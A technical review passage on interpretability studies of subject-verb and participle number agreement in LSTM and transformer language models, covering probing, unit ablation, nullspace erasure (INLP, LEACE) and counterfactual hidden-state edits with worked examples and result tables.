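Giulianelli and colleagues then tried to repair the state. They paused the network just after the subject, applied the probe and moved the state slightly in the direction that would bring the probe's prediction closer to the correct answer:

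$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{h}}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

$E$ is the probe's error on the correct label, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. They applied this to the hidden states and memory cells of both layers, then let the network read the rest of the sentence undisturbed. For a linear probe with the usual logarithmic error, the formula becomes

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,\mathbf{w}$$

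where $y$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. Take the invented state from earlier, (1.5, −0.5), with probe weights (2, 1) and a prediction of 0.92 for "plural". If the right answer is "singular", the step changes the state to about (0.58, −0.96), and the prediction drops to 0.55. The edit is a nudge that weakens the wrong reading without fully reversing it.

One test sentence began "An official estimate issued in 2003". Before the edit, the network gave *suggest* a slightly higher log probability than the correct form, *suggests* (−5.70 against −5.75). After the edit, *suggests* was clearly more likely than *suggest* (−5.69 against −6.44), mostly because the probability of *suggest* had fallen. The probabilities of the words in between hardly changed.

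Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the original sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the nonsense sentences, but most errors remained. There were only 41 original sentences, so the larger rise was a net gain of three, from 32 correct to 35. On the 369 nonsense sentences, the gain was 18, from 261 to 279.

The researchers supplied the correct grammatical number for every sentence, so 85.4 per cent does not measure what the network can do by itself. The repair is still evidence that the network uses the information they edited, because changing an unused copy would have had no effect. The network's own gates also had to carry the edit across several words before it could affect the verb. General disturbance is an unlikely explanation, since the edits had to push singular and plural sentences in opposite directions, each toward the correct number.

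The repair is evidence that the network uses information the probe can read. It does not show that the network can find the subject, because the researchers chose which word to edit and which number to push it towards. The case would have been stronger with random edits as a control, and with edits that pushed sentences the network got right towards the wrong number, which should produce errors.

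### Two units and their gates

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, searched the same English network for the parts responsible for number agreement. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured agreement on simple constructed sentences, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

Zeroing either of two units greatly reduced accuracy, but only when the subject was plural for unit 776 and only when it was singular for unit 988. A dash in the table means accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

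| Example | Intact network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |

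No other unit had a comparable effect. When the subject stood next to the verb, or only one or two adverbs came between them, the network handled agreement well without either unit. On the mixed Wikipedia sentences, zeroing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but zeroing unit 988 had no comparable effect, so testing only those sentences would not have revealed the role of 988.

The gates explain how one unit can hold on to a number while other nouns go by. An LSTM unit updates its memory cell $c$ and its output $h$ after each word as follows:

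$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is the candidate value. Three gates, each between 0 and 1, control the cell: the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the candidate is added, the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old value is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much the unit outputs.

When an idealised version of unit 988 processes "the boy near the cars", its forget gate is 0 and its input gate is 1 at *boy*, so the cell drops its old content and stores a new value, say −0.9 for singular. After that, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0. The candidate value at *cars* is +0.9, for plural, but the cell stays at 1 × (−0.9) + 0 × 0.9 = −0.9. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored value raises the probability of singular verb forms. If the gate values at *cars* were reversed, the cell would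 switch to +0.9 and favour a plural verb, in agreement with the attractor.

Lakretz and colleagues recorded the actual gate values and found nearly this pattern in both units, with unit 776 as the mirror image for plurals. The main difference was that the input gate stayed partly open for one word after the subject. They suggest this may help with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

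A probe trained on all units except 776 and 988 still predicted the subject's number correctly at first, but its predictions reversed at the attractor. The network therefore had a second system, spread over many units, that encoded the number of the latest noun. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units. Zeroing all ten impaired agreement in the easy sentences more than zeroing random groups of ten did. Removing 776 or 988 had so little effect on those sentences because the short-range units were enough.

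The two systems also help explain the two encodings that Giulianelli and colleagues had found, one around the subject and one that lasts until the verb. But the two studies disagree about where this network's errors arise. Giulianelli and colleagues trace them to number information that is already poor at the subject. Lakretz and colleagues observed that units 776 and 988 nearly always held the right number even when the network then chose the wrong verb, and they suspected interference from the short-range units. They based this on inspecting examples, not on a count. The disagreement may be partly due to method, since a probe on the whole state reads both systems at once, and partly to the sentences, which came from Wikipedia in one study and from templates in the other.

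The gates also need a signal for when to open, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that tracked sentence structure. They measured structure by the number of phrases still unfinished at each word, and chose examples in which this number did not simply increase with position in the sentence. A linear model predicted the number well from the network's state ($R^2$ = 0.85), with much of the weight on a few units.

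One of these, unit 1150, became active at the subject, stayed active until the main verb and then dropped sharply. It did this even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. Its connections to both number units, 776 and 988, were unusually strong, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. Activity in 1150 therefore helps the number units retain their stored values and limits the effect of new nouns.

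The link between unit 1150 and the gates of the number units is the least well-supported part of the mechanism. Zeroing the structure-tracking units as a group harmed agreement across attractors, but Lakretz and colleagues report no test in which they silenced 1150 alone and measured the effect on those gates. The evidence for its specific role comes from its activity and its connections. Still, a unit that stays active across a relative clause and shuts off at the main verb is hard to reconcile with a rule that ignores structure.

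### A prediction about nested sentences

A mechanism with so few units should have a limited capacity. In "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the network has to store both the number of *son* for *avoids* and the number of *girl* for *loves*. If the long-range units are storing the number of *son*, none are left to store the number of *girl* past *fathers*. The network should therefore get the number of the inner verb wrong, although that verb is closer to its subject than the outer verb is.

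Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this mechanism in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, and first checked that it appeared in more than one network. In 20 Italian LSTMs, zeroing the two most important units reduced average accuracy to chance for plural subjects followed by a singular attractor. Zeroing more units reduced it to about 10 per cent. Without these units, the networks defaulted to singular verbs, so the long-range system seems to serve mainly to store plurals. A similarly small group of units handled gender agreement.

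They then compared nested sentences with successive ones, in which the first verb comes before the second subject. In successive sentences, the number unit should reset after the first verb and be free for the second, and recordings of its activity confirmed this. The table covers cases where the two subjects differ in number.

| Example, translated | Prediction for the second subject's verb | Network | People |
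|---|---|---|---|
| The son says that the boy loves | Good | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Good | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| The son that the boy observes avoids | None, since short-range units may help | Better than chance | Better than chance |
| The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Poor | Worse than chance | Slightly better than chance |

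In sentences of the last type, the network usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, as the mechanism implies. It got the outer verb's number right much more often.

Lakretz and colleagues used the network to derive two predictions about human readers. They tested these on 61 Italian students, who read sentences one word at a time and reported violations. A missed violation counted as an error. The first prediction was that a difference in number between the two subjects would cause more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, and this held. The second was that this difficulty would grow when a phrase such as "next to the fathers" separated the inner subject from its verb. Errors did increase in that case, but the increase was not statistically significant.

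The successful prediction is weaker evidence about people than about the network. Lakretz and colleagues point out that an older theory, in which readers retrieve the subject from memory when they reach the verb, also predicts more errors on the inner verb. The failed prediction was more distinctive because it depended on the capacity limit.

### Lampinen's reply

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison with transformers in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, testing four sizes of GPT-2 in English. The models made almost no errors on the inner clause's verb when it came right after its subject. When three words separated the verb from its subject, the models performed below chance if the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. Lakretz and colleagues interpreted this as a failure of recursion,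 the ability to apply a rule within its own result, as when one clause sits inside another.

In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) objected that the people and the models had not taken the same test. The students had 40 practice trials at the start of each session and feedback after every answer, whereas the models had neither. Lampinen therefore gave Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion weights, two or eight grammatical sentences before each test item. None of these sentences used the test vocabulary or came from the hardest condition. The table shows the percentage of test items on which Chinchilla gave the wrong inner verb a higher probability than the right one.

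| Outer subject | Inner subject | Noun before the verb | No examples | Two | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | singular | plural | 91.8 | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| singular | singular | plural | 72.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| plural | singular | singular | 40.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| singular | plural | singular | 14.9 | 11.8 | 3.6 |

With two examples, Chinchilla and a version one-tenth its size both made fewer errors than the students in every condition. Eight examples without nesting also helped greatly, so the model was not just copying the structure of its examples. Another level of nesting raised the error rate in the hardest condition to 38.7 per cent, still below the human rate for the easier sentences.

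Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. When the students first saw the hardest structure after practice, they did not clearly do better than chance. They may have improved with repetition, but each of the 55 who finished saw that structure only five times, and the trend was not significant (p = 0.063). Millière takes these results to suggest that people, too, may need some experience with the task before they can handle the most complex cases.

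The comparison is still unequal. The students read Italian and could respond up to the end of the sentence, whereas Chinchilla read English, had to choose at the verb, and had learned from far more text than a person ever reads. But Lampinen's main point holds, because a few example sentences don't change a model's weights, so the model must already have had the ability when it scored below chance.

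This criticism does not apply to the account of the LSTM, which was based on the network's units and gates as well as its scores. The other models' scores also do not fit a prediction of that account. If the outer subject's number determines the inner verb's number, a network should fail whenever the two subjects differ in number, whichever is plural. Lakretz and colleagues retested the English LSTM alongside GPT-2. When the noun before the verb matched the outer subject in number, the LSTM fell below chance in both cases, while GPT-2 did so in only one.

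Without examples, Chinchilla erred 72 per cent of the time even when both subjects were singular, so the outer subject cannot have caused those errors. The errors were plural verbs, which in English also have the basic form of the verb. The three models failed on the same kind of sentence, but apparently for different reasons. Researchers had traced the reason inside the network only for the LSTM, and these experiments did not examine the internals of Chinchilla or GPT-2. Others have since looked for agreement neurons in transformers and erased grammatical number from BERT's hidden states.

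## Relative clauses and grammatical number in BERT

The repair of the English LSTM used a probe to nudge a hidden state towards the right answer. Stronger methods developed for BERT use a probe's weights to remove a property from a hidden state or reverse it. The most detailed results are for BERT-base, the 12-layer version, and cover the grammatical number of the subject and whether a word is inside a relative clause.

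### From a probe to an eraser

A linear probe computes the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, so it responds only to the part of a state that lies along the direction $\mathbf{w}$. Changes at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$ make no difference to it. Those directions form the probe's nullspace, and projecting a state onto the nullspace means subtracting the part that lies along $\mathbf{w}$:

$$P\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{w}$$

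The weighted sum of the new state is 0, whatever $\mathbf{h}$ was. For the invented state (1.5, −0.5) and the probe weights (2, 1) from earlier, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ is 2.5 and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}$ is 5, so we subtract half of (2, 1), which leaves (0.5, −1). The weighted sum is then 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.5.

One projection is often not enough. Suppose (1.5, −0.5) is the average state for plural subjects and (−0.5, −1) the average for singular ones. The same projection moves the singular average to (0.3, −0.6). The two averages are now closer together but still differ, so a new probe could learn to tell them apart.

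*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, projects the states onto its nullspace, and repeats both steps on the result until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension, at right angles to those already removed. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would reduce every state to zero, destroying everything else it encoded. A state with 768 dimensions can lose a few without much harm, but not hundreds.

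The method removes only what a linear classifier can find. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied it for 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small nonlinear network still predicted gender with 85 per cent accuracy.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased a property from BERT's final hidden states and measured how often the output step still produced the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the version below, the input included the word BERT had to produce, so accuracy was about 94 per cent before any erasure. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

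| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place (19) | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
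| Start of a phrase (2) | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase (2) | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between how accurately a probe predicts a property and how much erasing that property harms the model's performance (rank correlation of magnitude about 0.09, p = 0.871). They concluded that probe accuracy is weak evidence of whether a model uses a property.

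That conclusion is stronger than six data points allow, and it depends on how we measure the probe's success. The probe for names scores 93.5 per cent, but always guessing the most common label scores 86.1. If we rank the properties by how far the probe improves on such guessing, the correlation with the damage is 0.77. The damage is also hard to compare between properties, because INLP removes more dimensions for properties with more labels. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random did almost as much damage.

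The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a probe can find them far more often than guessing would, yet erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using it in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy slightly, by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions.

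When the word was hidden, erasing information about coarse parts of speech also had effects that general damage would not explain. Accuracy fell by 74 points on conjunctions and 66 on determiners such as *the*, but by only 9 on nouns and 12 on verbs. BERT began to predict content words in place of function words, such as *rotate* for *and*. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb in 3,982 cases, up from 200 before the erasure.

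Later layers can partly undo an erasure. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers but left the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. BERT's nonlinear layers apparently rebuilt the property from traces that INLP could not detect.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Changing a property to a particular value allows a more specific prediction than erasing it, which only shows whether the output gets worse. Relative clauses provide a good example. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb *is* stands outside the relative clause *that the officers love*, so it agrees with *skater*. If BERT treated the verb as inside the clause, it should make the verb agree with *officers*.

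In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested this with a method called AlterRep. They first used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training sentences paired "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" with "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so that *book* appeared both inside and outside a relative clause. All verbs were in the past tense, which doesn't mark number here, so that the eight directions wouldn't encode agreement.

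AlterRep then edits the hidden state of the masked main verb:

$$\mathbf{h}^{\pm} = \mathbf{h}_N \pm \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{8} |\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}|\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_N$ is what remains of the state after all eight projections. Each $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a classifier's direction, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards "inside". All eight classifiers predict "inside" for the plus version and "outside" for the minus version.

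The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the two-dimensional example, which has only one direction, the projection split (1.5, −0.5) into a remainder of (0.5, −1) and a removed part of (1, 0.5). With $\alpha$ = 1, the minus version subtracts the removed part from the remainder, giving the mirror image (−0.5, −1.5). Ravfogel and colleagues used $\alpha$ = 4, which would give (−3.5, −3), four times as far beyond the boundary as with $\alpha$ = 1.

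They predicted that the "inside" edit would raise the probability of the wrong verb form when the two nouns differed in number, and that the "outside" edit would lower it. They expected neither edit to have an effect if the nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause.

In layers 5 to 8 of BERT-base, the results partly matched. The probability of error averaged 8 per cent before editing. The "inside" edit raised it by up to 14 points, in layer 7. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, within the margin of error, but the low starting probability left little room for improvement. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the "outside" edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points and corrected up to 30 per cent of the choices.

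The control sentences showed no significant change, and edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also had an effect on other kinds, though a weaker one. BERT therefore seems to represent these clauses partly as a single category. BERT-large showed similar effects in layers 12 to 17 of 24. The "inside" edit had the predicted effect in some layers of three of the four smaller versions, but in neither layer of the smallest.

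In BERT-base, a probe could distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them with over 90 per cent accuracy at every layer above the input, yet only edits to the middle layers changed agreement as predicted. Ravfogel and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the negative results, since later nonlinear layers may use the information in a form that these edits don't reach. Edits to the upper layers may also come too late, because BERT may no longer need to know where the clause ends once the verb's hidden state contains the right number.

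Clause boundaries influence BERT's choice of verb but do not fully determine it. Even at its strongest, the edit brought the average probability of error to only about 22 per cent, so BERT still usually favoured the right verb.

### The route from noun to verb

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) traced when the verb gets its number. They distinguished a functional encoding of number, which the model uses, from a spurious one, which only a probe uses. To find the functional encoding in BERT-base, they erased number with INLP at one word and one layer at a time, then tested agreement on the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected.

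Probes found grammatical number in nouns and visible verbs at every layer. A masked verb starts with no information about number, since its input is always the same placeholder, but by the middle layers a probe could recover nearly all of it. The table shows how many percentage points erasing number at the subject or at the masked verb took off BERT's agreement accuracy.

| Layer | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
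|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased at the subject | 32 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erased at the masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most 1 point above layer 0. BERT's predictions thus depend on number information at the subject in the lower layers and at the verb in the upper ones. This supports the timing explanation for why AlterRep's edits no longer had the predicted effect after layer 8.

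Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number separately in nouns and verbs. The directions whose removal erased number from nouns had no effect on agreement when removed from the masked verb, and the verb directions had no effect when removed from the noun. This is a better control than removing random directions, because both sets carry number and come from the same procedure, yet each affects agreement only at its own kind of word. A probe trained on nouns may therefore be poor evidence of how BERT represents number in verbs.

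In layers 7 and 8, erasing number information at either the subject or the masked verb had little effect on accuracy. To find out how the information reaches the verb, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention between words. Stopping the masked verb from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, even across many layers. Stopping every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to about 40 points, with the largest effect when layers 2 to 8 were blocked. Most of the number information therefore reaches the verb through other words. Lasri and colleagues place the transfer between layers 3 and 8, but acknowledge that they cannot identify the exact layers.

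Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed number instead of erasing it. They used INLP to find up to eight number directions from the hidden states of subjects, then edited states as follows:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

Setting $\alpha$ = 1 erases number, and $\alpha$ = 2 produces the mirror image. Their strongest setting was $\alpha$ = 5. In the two-dimensional example, it takes (1.5, −0.5) to (−3.5, −3), as AlterRep does with $\alpha$ = 4.

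BERT chose correctly between *is* and *are* in 91.7 per cent of the test sentences. Reversing the number encoded at every word in layer 8 made it choose wrongly in 84.6 per cent. This is much stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy to 50 per cent, which might only mean that BERT was guessing. Reversing number at the subject alone lowered accuracy to 57.5 per cent.

The difference came from sentences with a second clue to the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", *admires* also shows that *author* is singular. Here, editing the subject had no effect, either alone or together with the extra verb, so other words must have held the number too. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only *author* shows the number, and reversing it at that word in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero.

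In layers 10 to 12, edits using directions learned from subjects had no effect, even when Hao and Linzen edited every word. Directions learned from verbs did have an effect in layer 12, where editing the masked verb alone cut accuracy to 7.6 per cent. These results agree with the separate noun and verb encodings and the late transfer that Lasri and colleagues found, although the two teams used different sentences and different edits. Twenty-five versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting weights gave results similar to the original's.

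Hao and Linzen also tested for side effects. Editing the number directions of words other than nouns and verbs did not make those words harder to predict, whereas editing eight random directions increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 52.8 on average.

Hao and Linzen conclude that linear encodings determine BERT's choice of verb form, and contrast this with the much smaller effects in the AlterRep study. But that study changed the position of a clause boundary, which affects agreement only indirectly, so we would expect a smaller effect. Their own result also comes from sentences with a uniform structure and the verbs *is* and *are*. They point out that other factors, such as which words tend to occur together, may matter more in ordinary text.

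### When the sentences make no sense

Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (*Does BERT really agree?*, 2022) tested those other factors using only behavioural tests. For each of nine sentence structures, they generated 10,000 grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "The gift in the origins reflects" and "The passion that identifies the sellers binds". Any noun between the subject and verb had the opposite number from the subject. They compared these sentences with meaningful ones of the same structures, some constructed and some from Wikipedia.

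BERT did well on the meaningful sentences. On the nonsense sentences, it still did well when the verb directly followed its subject, but fell close to chance when a prepositional phrase or relative clause containing an attractor came between them. The only easier structure on which it did less well was a clause without *that*, as in "The boy knows the girls play", where BERT may first treat *girls* as the object of *knows*. Adding *that* solved the problem.

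Goldberg had reported that BERT did well on the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues. Those tests did not separate results by these structures, so good performance on easier sentences could have hidden the failure. Lasri and colleagues report no human scores on their own items, and the people tested in the earlier LSTM study also found nonsense sentences harder.

In a further experiment, Lasri and colleagues replaced one word at a time in natural sentences. Changing the subject, or an attractor further from the verb, usually made little difference. Replacing the words nearest the verb hurt BERT's performance most, even when those words were in a separate clause and should not have affected agreement. BERT also often did better on Wikipedia sentences, which were part of its training data, than on new meaningful sentences. Its success at agreement across attractors therefore depends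 partly on familiar combinations of words.

The interventions show only that BERT takes the verb's number from the subject in ordinary sentences, most of which are easy, and in simple constructed sentences that make sense. None of them used nonsense sentences, so we don't know whether BERT fails on those because the subject's number never reaches the verb or because the attractor's number reaches it too. Probing the masked verb in the sentences BERT gets wrong would help decide between these explanations.

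### Completeness and selectivity

All these interventions assume that an edit changes the intended property and little else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how far this is true. Completeness is the degree to which an edit changes the target property as intended. Selectivity is the degree to which it leaves other properties alone. (This is not the selectivity of control tasks.)

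They measured both with validation probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the edits. For a property with two values, their definitions reduce to:

$$C_{\text{reverse}} = p, \qquad C_{\text{erase}} = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{|q' - q|}{\max(q,\,1-q)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the validation probe assigns to the new value after the edit. For another property, $q$ and $q'$ are the probabilities of one of its values before and after the edit. The reliability of an edit is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either is low, so an edit that changes nothing has low reliability even though it is perfectly selective.

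Canby and colleagues tested BERT on the Wikipedia sentences. The target was the subject's number, and the property to preserve was the number of a different noun just before the verb. These are the best results for edits to the masked verb's final hidden state:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses number along linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
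| Best gradient method | Reverses number using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases number in rounds | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases number from as few directions as possible | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep reversed number completely but also disturbed the number of the other noun. In layers 1 to 9, the gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep, possibly because BERT encodes number less linearly there. Canby and colleagues conclude that no method is reliable in every layer and that reversal is much better than erasure.

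The low scores for erasure partly reflect the measure. AlterRep used the same classifiers as INLP, so the directions are not the problem. A reversed state resembles one from a real sentence, with *boys* in place of *boy*, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so the validation probe was not trained on anything like an erased state. Suppose it picks singular or plural at random and assigns that choice a probability of 90 per cent. Its outputs would then carry no information about number, but completeness would be only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Canby and colleagues accept that unfamiliar states probably explain the poor scores, but they regard this as a problem with erasure itself.

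### Erasing less

Another response was to make erasure more precise. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a constant guess achieves the lowest expected loss of any linear classifier if and only if the average state is the same for every label. An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal. In the two-dimensional example, the averages (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1) differ by (2, 0.5). Projecting out that direction, instead of the probe's (2, 1), moves both averages to about (0.21, −0.82) in a single step.

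This simple version is Mean Projection. On the task of removing gender from word vectors, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining information less. LEACE adds a correction for the fact that states vary more in some directions than in others:

$$r(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} - W^{+} Q\, W(\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}})$$

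Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average state, $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, $Q$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. This edit changes the states least, in mean squared distance, of all linear edits that equalise the averages, with or without an added constant. It removes at most one direction for a property with two values, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Lasri and colleagues had removed between 17 and 70 directions per layer to erase number from nouns.

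Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the amnesic probing experiments with these methods. The table gives BERT's word accuracy (%) with the words visible.

| | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
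| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean Projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, as many directions as Mean Projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |

INLP needed 779 projections for grammatical relations and 765 for fine parts of speech, in a space of 768 dimensions. Random projections did even more damage than INLP in both cases, so those two results no longer count as evidence that BERT uses the properties. With Mean Projection and LEACE, removing the targeted directions did damage, but removing random ones did almost none. BERT does therefore use these properties, but far less than the original drops of more than 80 points suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to repeat the experiments on phrase boundaries.

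The criticism affects the number results less. Lasri and colleagues found that removing random directions did almost no harm, so the size of the deletion does not explain their findings. Incomplete erasure could still have made the effects at some layers look too small, particularly if later layers rebuilt the missing information. *LEACE* addresses that problem by erasing the property at every layer in turn.

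In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) edit hidden states without a guiding probe. Their method moves a hidden state in whatever direction most increases the score of the desired verb form relative to the original one. On Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, it scored higher than earlier methods on Canby and colleagues' measure of reliability. Its high completeness means that validation probes for subject number respond to the same edit as the output. The change in the verb, however, is not evidence that the model uses subject number, because an edit chosen to favour *are* over *is* would change the verb even in a model that did not represent number.

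## Two kinds of agreement in French

The BERT studies concerned agreement between a subject and its verb. French has a second kind of number agreement that looks almost the same on the page, although linguists analyse it differently. This makes it possible to test whether a model treats the two differently. In a talk, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *Assessing the ability of neural language models to abstract syntactic representations*, used a sentence that contains both:

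| Les | bureaux | en métal | qu' | il | a | vus | dans la rue | sont | beaux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | desks (plural) | of metal | that | he | has | seen (plural) | in the street | are (plural) | beautiful |

The main verb, *sont*, is plural because its subject, *bureaux*, is plural. To choose the correct form, a model has to ignore everything in between, including the singular nouns *métal* and *rue*. The word *que*, which shortens to *qu'* before a vowel, does not affect this agreement.

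*Vus* is a past participle, the form that combines with *a* ("has") to make a past tense. With this auxiliary, a participle agrees with its direct object instead of its subject, but only if the object comes before the participle. In "il a vu les bureaux" the object comes after it, so *vu* has no *-s*. In the relative clause, the object is *que*, which stands at the front of the clause and leaves the usual object position after the participle empty. Linguists call the link between *que* and this empty position a filler-gap dependency. *Que* has the same form in the singular and plural, so its number comes from *bureaux*, the noun it refers to.

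If a model's processing follows the grammar, its choice of *vus* should depend on *que*, but its choice of *sont* should not. Li and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study with behavioural tests, probes and interventions on the same French models.

### How far surface heuristics get

The test sentences came from French books in the Project Gutenberg collection. An automatic parser found 68,497 sentences with a participle that agrees with a noun before *que*, and 27,582 with a relative clause between the subject and the main verb. On average, the cue came 5 words before the participle and 11 before the verb. The test compared five 16-layer transformers with five LSTMs, all trained to predict the next word of French Wikipedia. Each model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of the participle or verb. The transformers had about 127 million weights and the LSTMs 48 million, so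 the comparison did not control for model size.

The transformers chose correctly in 98.9 per cent of the verb sentences and 94.6 per cent of the participle sentences. These scores look less impressive next to those of five surface heuristics.

| Rule for choosing the number | Participle | Main verb |
|---|---|---|
| Match the first noun in the sentence | 69.5 | 83.7 |
| Match the nearest noun | 88.6 | 77.5 |
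| Match the nearest word marked for number | 60.3 | 66.9 |
| Use whichever number is more common so far | 70.0 | 75.9 |
| Match the noun before the nearest *que* | 95.7 | 91.6 |
| LSTM | 82.1 | 94.3 |
| Transformer | 94.6 | 98.9 |

The rule "match the noun before *que*" scores higher than the transformer on participle agreement. The rule does well because that noun is usually the one *que* refers to. It fails on phrases like *bureaux en métal qu'il a vus*, where it picks *métal* instead of *bureaux*. The transformer's overall score on participles is therefore no evidence that it has learned more than this rule.

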